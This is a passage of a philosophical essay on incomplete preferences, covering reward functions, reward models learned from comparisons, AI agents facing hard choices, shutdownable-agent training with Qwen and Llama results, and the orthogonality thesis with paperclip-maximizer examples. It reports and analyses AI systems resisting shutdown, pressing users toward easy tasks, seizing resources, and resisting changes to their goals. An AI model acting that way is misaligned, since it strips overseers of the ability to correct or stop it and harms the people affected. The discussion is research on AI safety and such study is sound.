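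Someone can sensibly say that whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case, yet have a firm preference in every case, so answering "depends" does not establish a gap in their ranking. Many models still gave neutral answers when they faced detailed dilemmas, which is better evidence that they lacked a ranking. But Mahajan and colleagues left both kinds of neutral answer out of their rankings and did not test whether a slight improvement to one side would change a model's answer. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) has the same limitation. It reports that some models expressed no clear preference in more than half of their answers about fairness and privacy, which could mean either a tie between the two values or a gap in the ranking.

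Refusing to trade one thing for another does not by itself make a ranking incomplete. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models choosing between patients often did not treat having dependent children as making up for a worse criminal record, although people did. A model that always puts the criminal record first still has a complete ranking, like the truthful doctor's.

A model may also need to recognize gaps in other people's preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether four models do this. Suppose a user says only that she likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries, then dates. Her ranking doesn't settle whether she would rather have an apple and a date or a banana and some cherries. Yet all four models almost always chose the bundle with her favourite item, usually without stating that this was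 an assumption. They did so even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained twenty.

Telling the models that they could answer "not enough information" helped, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to give that answer in some cases where the user's preferences settled the choice. Newer models may do better. Filling a gap in the user's preferences is an easy mistake to miss in practice, because a shopping assistant that did so would send the user an apple and she might never notice that she hadn't asked for it.

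## What a single reward number leaves out in AI systems

The way developers train a shopping assistant may lead it to fill gaps in its user's preferences. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a single number, called a scalar reward, after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher total.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of numerical rewards. If this is true, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

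Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals the hypothesis is true of. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of what an agent observes and does, and over lotteries between histories. A reward function can express the goal if and only if these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth axiom about time. The fifth says that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step. The value of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is then

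u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the first step.

Completeness is the first of the five axioms, so a goal that leaves some options unranked against each other has no reward function, even if it involves no risk and only one step. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that reward functions can encode only goals that rule out incommensurability and incomparability. The theorem does not show that people's goals ought to meet this condition.

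The axiom about time excludes other goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot paints two rooms in turn, and its owner wants them to be different colours but doesn't mind which room is which colour. Painting the second room blue must earn more reward than painting it red if the first room is red, and less if the first room is blue. A reward that depends only on the current room and its colour cannot meet both conditions.

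Keeping a promise is similar, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. In these cases, a single number can reward the right choice if the description of the current situation includes the relevant history, such as the colour of the first room. But adding to the description would not help if the owner could not rank two colour schemes.

### Adding up several objectives

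In 2021 Sutton, David Silver and two colleagues went further in *Reward is enough*, arguing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. They accepted that agents may have many objectives, but said that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations exclude some reasonable compromises.

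Suppose a mobile clinic can spend ten hours in one village, ten hours in another, or four hours in each, with two hours lost to driving. If the reward is a weighted sum of the hours, with weight w for the first village and 1 − w for the second, the three schedules score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no value of w gives the split schedule the highest score.

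This limit applies to weighted sums, not to all single numbers. A health officer could score each day by the hours in the worse-served village, which gives the split day 4 and the other two schedules 0. The program would need a running total for each village to turn this score into hourly rewards, because another hour in a village raises the score only if that village is behind. The split day may still not be the best choice. Alternating between the villages from day to day gives each an average of five hours a day, which is better than four if patients can wait until the next day.

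Some goals have no scalar reward even though they can rank every option. Vamplew and colleagues mention rankings that give one objective absolute priority, like the truthful doctor's. Bowling and colleagues discuss limits on averages. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest average speed that keeps average risk at or below 2. It prefers a policy with speed 5 and risk 2 to one with speed 10 and risk 3, which breaks the limit. Now suppose the firm mixes each policy equally with leaving the taxi parked, which has speed 0 and risk 1. The slower mixture has speed 2.5 and risk 1.5, while the faster one has speed 5 and risk 2. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the firm now prefers the faster one, a reversal that violates independence.

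Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single reward could combine all of an animal's objectives. Animals seek food, water and company and avoid pain, and they must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours. This doesn't rule out a single reward, because the reward for eating could depend on how hungry the animal is. The researchers' point about changing goals is stronger. If the health officer doubles the weight on the second village, a program that has learned about each village separately can adjust immediately, while one that has seen only totals has to learn again.

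### Rewards learned from comparisons

Chatbot developers usually derive at least part of the reward function from people's judgments. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

This method needs an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. In the standard version, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. For two answers x and y, with rewards r(x) and r(y) on a suitable scale, this becomes

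P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Like the formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices, this one treats a 50–50 split as a tie.

Suppose people comparing drafts of a wedding speech can't rank a funny draft against a moving one, so they choose each half the time, and the model gives both the same reward. They also choose a slightly funnier version over the original funny draft 95% of the time. If nobody compares the funnier version with the moving draft, the model predicts that people would choose the funnier one 95% of the time, because it treats their inability to rank the first two drafts as a tie.

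Collecting the missing comparison only partly helps. Suppose people choose the funnier version over the moving draft only half the time. No set of rewards fits all three results. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards predict that people will choose the funnier version over the moving draft about 66% of the time. The model treats the difference from 50% as noise, and a chatbot trained to maximize the reward will produce the funnier speech.

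The same data could also come from a group in which half the people always prefer humour and half always prefer sentiment. Even one person's choice can be ambiguous. Kangyu Wang, in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, observes that someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after further deliberation. Letting people abstain would preserve more information, and *DPO Unchained* (2025) develops a theory of choice that includes abstention. But people may also abstain when they find two options equally good, so developers would still need the small-improvement test.

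### Whether machines can recognize hard choices

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot identify incommensurable options. He calls this the Identification Problem and traces it to the two usual ways of handling several objectives.

An AI system with several objectives can combine them into a single score. A self-driving car's planning software, for example, may score each possible path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests, without claiming that the weights express a considered view about how to distribute risk. Any such score ranks one path above the other or ranks them equal, so it cannot represent two paths as incommensurable.

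The other way is to find the Pareto set, which contains every option that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Researchers used this method to compare hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers in the United States. The rules differed in how many patients died, how far the organs travelled and how equal access was across regions. They identified rules that were worse overall and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

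Wang thinks this was a sensible use of the method, but he denies that two options must be incommensurable if both are in the Pareto set. If an agent's objectives are to save lives and to enjoy desserts, preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake can both be in the set, although the choice between them is easy. The set can also contain options that are exactly equal in value.

He is right about both methods, but his own remedy shows that optimization does not always have this limit. He proposes an ensemble, a group of reward models that give the objectives slightly different weights. The agent prefers one option to another if every model ranks it higher, is indifferent if every model scores the two equally, and classifies the choice as hard if the models disagree.

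Wang's ensemble of models is a multi-utility representation, with one function for each acceptable weighing of the objectives. When the functions disagree about two options, a small improvement to one option may not end the disagreement, as in the choice between law and music. A Pareto set has one function for each objective, so it leaves far too many pairs of options unranked. The ensemble avoids this, but someone has to decide which weights are acceptable. Engineers also often train several models on the same data to find out where the data are too sparse to support a prediction. Disagreement among those models is a reason to collect more data, whereas Wang wants the models in the ensemble to disagree even when the agent knows all the facts.

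Language models complicate Wang's argument. A chatbot asked about Sartre's pupil can say that the pupil's choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that the chatbot is predicting text, not choosing between real options, so it has no cities or careers to weigh. This reply is reasonable for a chatbot that only gives advice, but less so for an agent that books a user's flight, because the booking determines where the user goes, whatever happens inside the agent.

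He also rejects the suggestion that a choice is hard when the model's probabilities are evenly spread. A 50–50 split could reflect a tie or a lack of information. He goes too far in saying that choices alone cannot distinguish incommensurability from equality, because his own small-improvement test does so, at least when an agent clearly prefers the improved option to the original. He doubts that ordinary people can make this distinction reliably enough to provide training data. Most of Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects seemed able to make it, which suggests that collecting such data is more practical than he thinks.

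### Handing hard choices to people

Several writers raised the problem before Wang. In 2020 Roel Dobbe and colleagues proposed addressing uncertainty about values in AI through what they called sociotechnical commitments. In 2021 the philosopher Bryce Goodman argued that hard choices in human life place a "hard limit" on building decision-making AI. Chang cites Goodman in her 2024 chapter *Human in the Loop!* and writes that in hard choices "a machine should halt its processing and await human input".

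Chang's proposal fits her view that people can create reasons by committing themselves to an option, because a machine that silently chose someone's career would take away that opportunity. People who reject that view can still want to make such choices themselves, because they have to live with the results.

Wang makes several criticisms.

- Chang does not say which kinds of AI she means, and neither she nor Goodman discusses language models that can describe a choice as hard.
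- She assumes that machines making choices for people must recognize hard choices, although people have long relied on ordinary computer programs that do not.
- She defines hard choices in terms of practical reasons, to which he thinks no current machine responds.
- Waiting for a person can defeat the purpose of automation, as when a car has a fraction of a second to brake.

The criticism about practical reasons is the weakest. A machine does not have to respond to reasons itself to detect that its user's reasons leave two options unranked, just as a thermometer can measure temperature without feeling heat. Wang also largely answers the objection raised by his own comparison with ordinary programs, since he notes that AI agents do more varied work with less supervision.

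The point about speed is a serious objection to interrupting people during every hard choice, but people can often decide in advance. The policymakers who choose a rule for distributing livers don't have to meet whenever a liver becomes available. A public authority could similarly decide how cars should trade speed against risk, so nobody would have to take the wheel.

An agent that recognizes a hard choice still has to act when no person is available. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem. The agent can pick at random, but Wang thinks that resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as a person may do by reconsidering her aims. In his view, current AI agents lack the autonomy to revise their own objectives this way. He is also unsure whether developers should let them, because an agent that can change its aims may adopt ones its users would reject.

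How much this matters depends on whether an arbitrary choice is good enough. Raz and Sen would permit the agent to take any option that is not worse than another, if the user would accept either. That seems fine for choosing a holiday, but for Sartre's pupil, a machine's choice would be a poor substitute for making up his own mind, whether the machine chose at random or by revising its own aims.

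### Scores without reasons

A reward function can also rank every option correctly and still leave out why they rank as they do. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that rewards, like utilities, have meaning only through the preferences they represent.

This matters when a system meets cases that its training did not cover. Suppose people rate a chatbot's advice to sons whose mothers are in hospital. They rate it highly for telling a healthy son to visit and poorly for telling him to stay away because hospitals depress him. A reward model could match these ratings by giving high scores to advice to visit, or by giving low scores to advice that accepts a son's comfort as a reason to avoid his mother. Neither rule settles what the chatbot should say to a son whose mother used to beat him. Someone who understands why it was callous to stay away because hospitals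 are depressing can see that this son's reason is different.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that AI systems should model how people arrive at preferences. They describe human decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options by particular standards, such as honesty or helpfulness. They then weigh these evaluations against one another where they can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they decide what to do with the resulting ranking. A utility function records at most the outcome of the weighing, and omits the separate evaluations and the justification for the trade-off.

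A model of these stages could distinguish between two mistakes that could produce the same wrong score. If the chatbot misunderstands what honesty requires, it needs a better concept of honesty, but if it understands honesty and gives it too little importance, it needs a different weighting.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want developers to align AI systems with the standards that suit their social roles, such as being a good assistant, instead of with anyone's preferences. This is close to Anderson's view that people owe different things to others in different relationships. Wang objects that such standards can also produce hard choices. A good assistant should be both frank and kind, for example, but sometimes neither the franker nor the kinder answer is better. His objection shows that role standards don't remove gaps, but these standards could still explain which considerations a system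 should weigh and which it should ignore.

### Gaps by design

People may want an AI system to have incomplete preferences so that it reflects their own faithfully. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give safety as another reason. An assistant that gets 9 points for an easy task and 5 for a hard one, and tries to maximize its total across all tasks, has an incentive to persuade users to give it easy tasks. It would lack this incentive if it had preferences only about how to do each task, not about which tasks it received.

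*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) applies a similar idea to the worry that an agent might resist shutdown in order to keep pursuing its goals. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that end in shutdown after the same length of time. An agent might prefer two coins to one when both options end in early shutdown, and four coins to three when both end in late shutdown, but have no preference between any option that ends early and any that ends late. Together with other conditions, this implies that the agent will never give anything up to make shutdown come later or sooner.

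Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents in this way with an unusual reward. An agent goes through the same situation many times. Its reward each time is the value of the coins it collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length, multiplied by a factor that falls when it repeats a length. With two possible lengths and the paper's setting for this factor, after one long run the next reward is multiplied by about 0.95 for another long run, or 1.05 for a short one. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can in a run of that length.

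A scalar reward can therefore produce behaviour that no single utility function over individual runs describes. The reward depends on the whole series of runs, while the gap in the agent's preferences concerns its choice within a single run. This is a gap rather than a tie because the agent's choices pass the small-improvement test. If the coin in the longer run doubles in value, its share-based reward stays the same, so the agent should still choose each length half the time.

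The latest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, the probability of choosing the longer run was 99.5% for Qwen and 78.9% for Llama. After training, it was 48.7% and 50.2%, and both models still avoided the worse option of each length. The researchers then tested a kind of prompt that training had not included, in which a model could delay its likely shutdown by accepting a lower score for each possible length. The average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

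This is progress on a new kind of problem, but 30% is still far from zero. Llama also became reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it had partly learned to avoid the subject of shutdown instead of learning the intended preferences.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents give up too much performance. If a short run offers two coins and a long one offers four, an ordinary agent takes the long run and gets four, while the neutral agent takes each run half the time and averages three. If the long run offers 100 coins, the neutral agent still chooses the same way and averages 51. The loss can grow without limit, because the agent ignores every improvement that comes from running longer.

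That insensitivity is also supposed to keep the agent from resisting shutdown. Whether the drawback is acceptable depends on how likely a more ordinary agent is to resist, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments and experiments do not establish a serious risk of catastrophe. Developers could lessen the drawback by letting people decide how long an agent runs. If an agent needed another hour to finish a job, its user could extend the run, and the agent would not need any preference of its own for staying on.

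## Whether pluralist rationality limits the ends an agent can hold

Thornley's proposal leaves an agent with no preference about when it shuts down, but it doesn't determine what the agent pursues before then. Someone who hopes that a fully rational agent would have decent ends needs a theory on which some ends are irrational. She also has to show that a highly capable agent must be rational in that sense, because an agent can still pursue an end that is irrational.

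### Why gaps exclude no ends

Dropping the completeness axiom does not make any end irrational. It can only widen the range of agents who count as rational, since anyone who satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms also satisfies the remaining ones.

Suppose a man wants to count the grains of sand on one beach and the pebbles on another, and can't rank an hour of one against an hour of the other. Two utility functions can describe his preferences just as well as they can describe those of a woman choosing between law and music. The theorems about sets of utility functions restrict how his preferences fit together, but not what they are about.

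Raz would still criticize the sand counter, but on the ground that reasons come from what is good about an action. On this view, the man has a reason to count only if something is good about counting. A person could accept this claim about value whether or not her preferences were complete.

### Anderson's rules for justifying a value

Anderson's theory rules out more, because an attitude has to survive an exchange of reasons with other people. Piper lists the seven rules Anderson sets for this exchange.

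- Everyone admits that there may always be a gap between their actual attitudes and rational ones.
- Everyone has equal authority to criticize and to make proposals.
- The dialogue excludes nobody who is competent to take part.
- People apply reasons consistently to their own proposals and to other people's.
- They aim for agreement or a common point of view.
- They try to settle their differences by working from reasons they all accept.
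- They have ways to introduce new reasons and to criticize the ones they currently accept.

None of these rules mentions a particular end, so the sand counter fails only if he can't give the others a reason they would accept. Anderson thinks people defend an ideal by telling a story that gives it a point and shows what its critics have missed. The man could tell such a story if he were tracking the erosion of the beach or if counting quieted his mind, but not if he could say only that someone ought to count as many grains as possible.

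They would be judging him by what they already care about. Anderson accepts this, because she thinks the dialogue needs some overlap in what people count as reasons, or at least some shared intuitions or a willingness to try unfamiliar practices. In a society of devoted sand counters, a man who found counting pointless would be the one who had to explain himself. Anderson could answer that the counters must let outsiders join the discussion. But if the counters and the outsiders shared no reasons, the discussion could not show that either side was mistaken.

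Racism is a more serious test, because Anderson wants her theory to condemn it. A reviewer of her book argued in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* in 1995 that her account of rationality cannot rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies.

The rules of dialogue might not exclude every prejudiced end. A racist who won't accept criticism from people of another race breaks the rule about equal authority. But people have to accept that rule before the dialogue begins, so the dialogue gives him no argument for it. The rule against exclusion protects only those who are competent to take part, and racists have often denied that their victims are competent. Even people who sincerely follow every rule may share prejudices that none of them notices, like the men who thought it was respectful to compliment their female colleagues on their looks.

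The reviewer also thought this failure allows Anderson's theory to account for the complexity of racism. That seems plausible, because if a whole community can treat racist reasons as good ones, racism is more than a mistake in reasoning that a careful person would catch.

### Piper's outsider

Piper worries that the rules condemn too much. She imagines a man who grew up in one culture, lives in a second and commutes to a third. All three have ostracized and punished him, so he trusts almost nobody. Yet he has had to learn more about each culture than any of its members knows. He sees loneliness and coming face to face with death as reasons for a way of life, while other people see them as reasons against it. He knows the accepted procedures for raising a new consideration, but he stays out of the dialogue because he thinks only some shocking gesture would make the others understand, and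 he is unwilling to make one.

The members of these communities would not endorse his values, but Piper thinks he can still make sense of those values. On her alternative test, a person can recognize his unusual values as rational, whatever any community thinks of them, if he can explain them by his experiences and cite them as reasons for what he does and feels, and if the values and experiences are coherent. She also asks, in her review and in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, why a pluralist about value needs a single global standard of rationality, given that rationality is itself a value.

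Anderson can answer part of this. She distinguishes what is valuable from what is important to a particular person, so on her view people can agree that it makes sense for this man to value solitude without wanting any themselves. Piper expects her own readers to recognize the man's integrity once they have heard his reasons, and hearing them is a small version of the dialogue Anderson describes. His case shows that actual communities can be bad judges, but his values could still hold up in a fair exchange with people able to listen.

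But this defence makes Anderson's test easier to pass. If other people need only understand how a person's history would lead him to value what he does, many strange ends will qualify. Piper's test is looser still, since a racist whose upbringing explains his contempt, and who acts on it consistently, seems to meet all three of her conditions. Piper can accept this because she denies that rational values are always morally acceptable, but it means that a person's rationality gives others little assurance that his ends are morally acceptable.

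### Acting for what seems good

Raz places a different kind of limit on ends. He holds that people who act intentionally act for what they take to be reasons, and that a reason is a fact that gives the action some value. So anyone who acts intentionally believes there is something good about what she is doing. Philosophers call this acting under the guise of the good.

This condition excludes only ends in which the agent sees nothing good at all. A thief meets it because he sees something good in having the money, and the sand counter meets it if he believes, even wrongly, that counting is worthwhile. In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, someone wants a saucer of mud but has nothing to say about what would be desirable about having it, so we would not understand why he wants it.

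Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that people do not always desire what they believe is good. Tired, depressed or despairing people often see some good they could do and have no desire to do it. Others are so angry or spiteful that they want to do something because it is harmful.

Raz claims that people act only for what seems good to them. A depressed person who sees something as good but isn't moved to pursue it is consistent with this claim, because Raz doesn't say that everything that seems good moves people to act. Spite is harder for him to explain. Suppose a man scratches his rival's car, knowing that he will gain nothing by it. Raz can say that the man sees some good in getting even, and this is often true. But if every satisfaction counts as a good the agent has seen, no case of spite could count against the theory, and the theory would exclude hardly any ends, since people can take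 satisfaction in almost anything.

### Coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street thinks a person's reasons depend on the values that person happens to start with. On her view, someone whose values are bizarre but coherent is not making a mistake. Philosophers often test such views on an imaginary Caligula who has perfectly coherent values and wants to torture people for fun. Street's view seems to imply that he has reason to do it. Anderson can disagree, because Caligula's victims would have equal authority to object.

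In a 2009 article, Street defended a milder eccentric, Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out her argument and disputes it.

Street considers two versions of the man. In one, his preferences change at midnight. He happily schedules an agonizing operation for Tuesday, then tries to escape it when the day comes, so his earlier self and his Tuesday self effectively work against each other. In the other, the man, whom she calls Indy, is just as indifferent when Tuesday comes. He feels the pain with a detachment that keeps him from really suffering, as a Buddhist monk might feel hot coals. Indy is peculiar, but he doesn't seem irrational.

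The post's objection is that Indy is not indifferent to Tuesdays as such. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and conclude that it must be Tuesday. He may simply want to avoid suffering, which for him never happens on that day. To find out, we could offer him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when a machine would make him believe it was Wednesday so that he couldn't detach himself. Choosing Wednesday would show that he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, while choosing Tuesday would make him look as irrational as Parfit thought.

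This is a good objection to Street's portrait of Indy, because it shows that he seems sane only while his indifference does him no harm. But it doesn't show that someone who chose the Tuesday machine would be contradicting himself. Street could say that he is coherent, just very unlike other people, and the only reply the post supports is that his choice seems irrational, as it surely does to most of us. Neither side denies that such a man could exist or that he could skillfully schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

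### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays to separate intelligence from rationality. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", and the man could have plenty of that skill.

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent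 for long.

The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, learning that something is good would not by itself make an agent want it. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

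Bostrom's claim is about what is possible, and he adds that giving an advanced AI a chosen goal may be hard in practice. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes this claim from the stronger one that an intelligent agent faces no difficulty in pursuing a strange goal beyond the difficulty of achieving it. He imagines an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could presumably use the same plans.

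Anderson and Bostrom can therefore both be right. On Anderson's theory, wanting as many paperclips as possible to exist, and not for the sake of anyone or anything else, is a clear example of an irrational end. Bostrom thinks a very intelligent agent could still have that end.

### An agent that wants paperclips and staples

In a well-known example of Bostrom's, an AI's only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. A critic of the maximizing model might suspect that the AI is dangerous because it ranks everything on one scale.

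Consider instead an agent that values both paperclips and staples, with no fixed rate of exchange between them. It prefers one outcome to another if and only if the first contains at least as many of each and more of at least one. It has ten kilograms of wire, and each kilogram makes 1,000 paperclips or 2,000 staples.

| Plan | Wire used | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 kg | 6,000 | 8,000 |
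| B | 10 kg | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| C | 20 kg | 12,000 | 16,000 |

An agent can have incomplete preferences and still have ends as arbitrary as those of a paperclip maximizer. For example, an agent that values only paperclips and staples might have no preference between outcome A, which contains more paperclips, and outcome B, which contains more staples. Adding one paperclip to A would improve it but would not make the agent prefer it to B, so the agent does not rank A and B as equally good. A multi-utility representation of these preferences needs only two functions, one that counts paperclips and one that counts staples.

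The agent also has a reason to get more wire. It could make twice as much with twenty kilograms as with ten, and it prefers the larger output. If it gives up nothing it values by gathering the extra wire, no plan that stops at ten kilograms is maximal, so the agent may not stop there even under Sen's permissive rule.

The gap does make some difference. With 20 kilograms of wire, the agent could also make 20,000 paperclips and no staples, which it does not prefer to A. If it gathers the wire without deciding how to use it, it can't be sure of ending up with something it prefers to A. It has to compare whole plans and keep to the one it chooses, like the traveller who has taken the right-hand box. But planning is part of what Bostrom means by intelligence, so a capable agent should manage this.

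The agent may also turn down resources that an agent trading paperclips against staples at a fixed rate would have to take. Suppose seizing a factory would result in a million more paperclips but one fewer staple. Since the agent can't rank the two outcomes, it may leave the factory alone. This offers little protection if the agent can find resources that help with both goals. Wire, energy and computing power are useful for making both, and Bostrom expects advanced technology to make matter and energy useful for almost any goal.

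*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but points out that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether gaining a factory but losing one staple makes an agent more powerful depends on how much staples matter to it.

Even an agent with a reason to gather resources may not gather them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that writers on AI risk often move too quickly from the claim that something would help agents achieve their goals to the claim that agents are likely to pursue it. If the wire's owners would scrap the agent for stealing it, theft might leave the agent with fewer paperclips and fewer staples. Bostrom says that agents may not find it worthwhile to acquire resources if they have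 no easy way to do so or if their rivals are as powerful as they are. The example shows that incomplete preferences do not remove the reason to gather resources, but showing that an agent would act on that reason on a dangerous scale takes further argument.

Modest goals do not reliably remove the reason either. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only 32 paperclips and maximizes expected utility. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking as long as it had no better use for the resources.

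Giving up promotion can matter more than giving up completeness. An agent might treat paperclips with something like respect, so that it wouldn't melt one down to make two, just as the truthful doctor wouldn't tell one lie to prevent five. It would have reasons to protect existing paperclips but no reason to make more, so it may have much less use for the world's steel. This way of valuing is closer to what Anderson describes, though paperclips are an absurd object for it. Such an agent is not necessarily safe, because if it would do anything to keep a particular paperclip from harm, it could be very dangerous to anyone who needed to move that paperclip.

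### Whether intelligence includes judging one's own goals

Bostrom's definition of intelligence may be too narrow for the agents he worries about. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that skill at reaching goals can be combined with any goal. But they think an AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence of the kind people have, and people can reflect on their goals and revise them.

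Müller and Cannon point out that a chess program is harmless as long as it considers only the board. To become a threat, it would have to step outside the game and notice, for example, that it could win by killing its opponent. An adult playing a child can also step outside the game, realize that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. They ask why an AI that could consider murder would be unable to ask whether winning matters, and they see no principled reason to allow the first and rule out the second.

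Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that such an AI could ask the question but would need a standard for answering it. If a paperclip maximizer considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, its goal is still to maximize paperclips, so it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to and will usually keep the one it has.

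A paperclip maximizer would change its goal in unusual circumstances. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds, unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer accepts, but only because this leads to more paperclips.

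Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals when the goals conflict. An agent that wants both paperclips and staples faces such a conflict whenever it divides its wire between them. It might decide that one paperclip is worth three staples, and then make only paperclips. By its original standards this would be no worse than what it did before, since no other use of the wire would give it more of one without fewer of the other. So it has no reason to resist if its designers want to fill the gaps in its preferences. But if they tried to make it care about ecosystems instead, it would expect fewer paperclips and fewer staples, and would have the same reason to resist as the paperclip maximizer.

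Having several values seems able to help people revise their ends, but only if the values are of the right kind. A woman who cares about both her career and her honesty can criticize what she does for her career when it is dishonest. An agent that cares only about paperclips and staples can't use either one to discover that it should care about people.

Häggström admits that his argument is partly circular, since it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of this kind. The assumption would be false if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and any such agent that knew them had to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out. He also describes an intermediate possibility, suggested by Stuart Armstrong, in which reflection leads agents with many different starting goals toward a limited number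 of final ones. Developers would then have to make sure that an AI started with a goal from which reflection would lead to a good final goal.

The first condition is a common view among philosophers. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward the existence of objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism, the view that moral judgments are connected with motivation. In its strongest form, internalism holds that nobody can sincerely judge that she morally ought to do something without being motivated to do it.

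Dung argues that even this does not make a superintelligent AI moral. A professor could write excellent papers on ethics and not care at all about acting morally. A strong internalist accepts that such a person could exist, but says that the professor is not making genuine moral judgments. If an AI announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the internalist would likewise say that it had not really judged killing to be wrong, and people would be no safer. Raz's view has the same limitation. If a machine made paperclips without seeing anything good in them, he could deny that it was acting for reasons, but this would not stop it from making them.

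### Understanding reasons and acting on them

Müller and Cannon are right that a generally intelligent agent needs to understand reasons. Suppose the paperclip-and-staple agent has to buy wire from a steelworks. It will do better if it knows that offering the manager money to betray a friend would insult her, that she would resent a broken promise, and that an apology might help. The agent would need to know a good deal about expressive norms, but it could use that knowledge to predict what other people will do, as a confidence trickster uses his knowledge of loyalty.

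Some recent work suggests that an agent could not have this understanding without being influenced by it. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that language models already seem to respond somewhat to reasons, because they cannot handle demanding conversations without keeping track of what their users want and why. It asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons should not respond to its own.

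Perhaps it would, but this does not settle which reasons the agent would have. If it cares only about paperclips and staples, then by its own standards it has a reason to get more wire, and responding to that reason would make it a better manufacturer. A more hopeful conclusion would require showing that the manager's reasons for being loyal to her friend are also reasons for the agent. Anderson might say that they are, but if the agent shares no concerns with anyone else, the dialogue she describes would have no basis.

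Existing language models also give some evidence that a system can judge one outcome better than another without being more motivated to pursue it. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested did no better work for outcomes they ranked higher. A system's ability to recognize good reasons is therefore not enough to show that it will act on them.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis on the grounds that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so that values shape what an organism learns. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent could become intelligent without caring about anything, but it doesn't show that the agent must care about any particular thing. For example, an agent that wants paperclips and staples has plenty of reason to learn about metals, machines and people.

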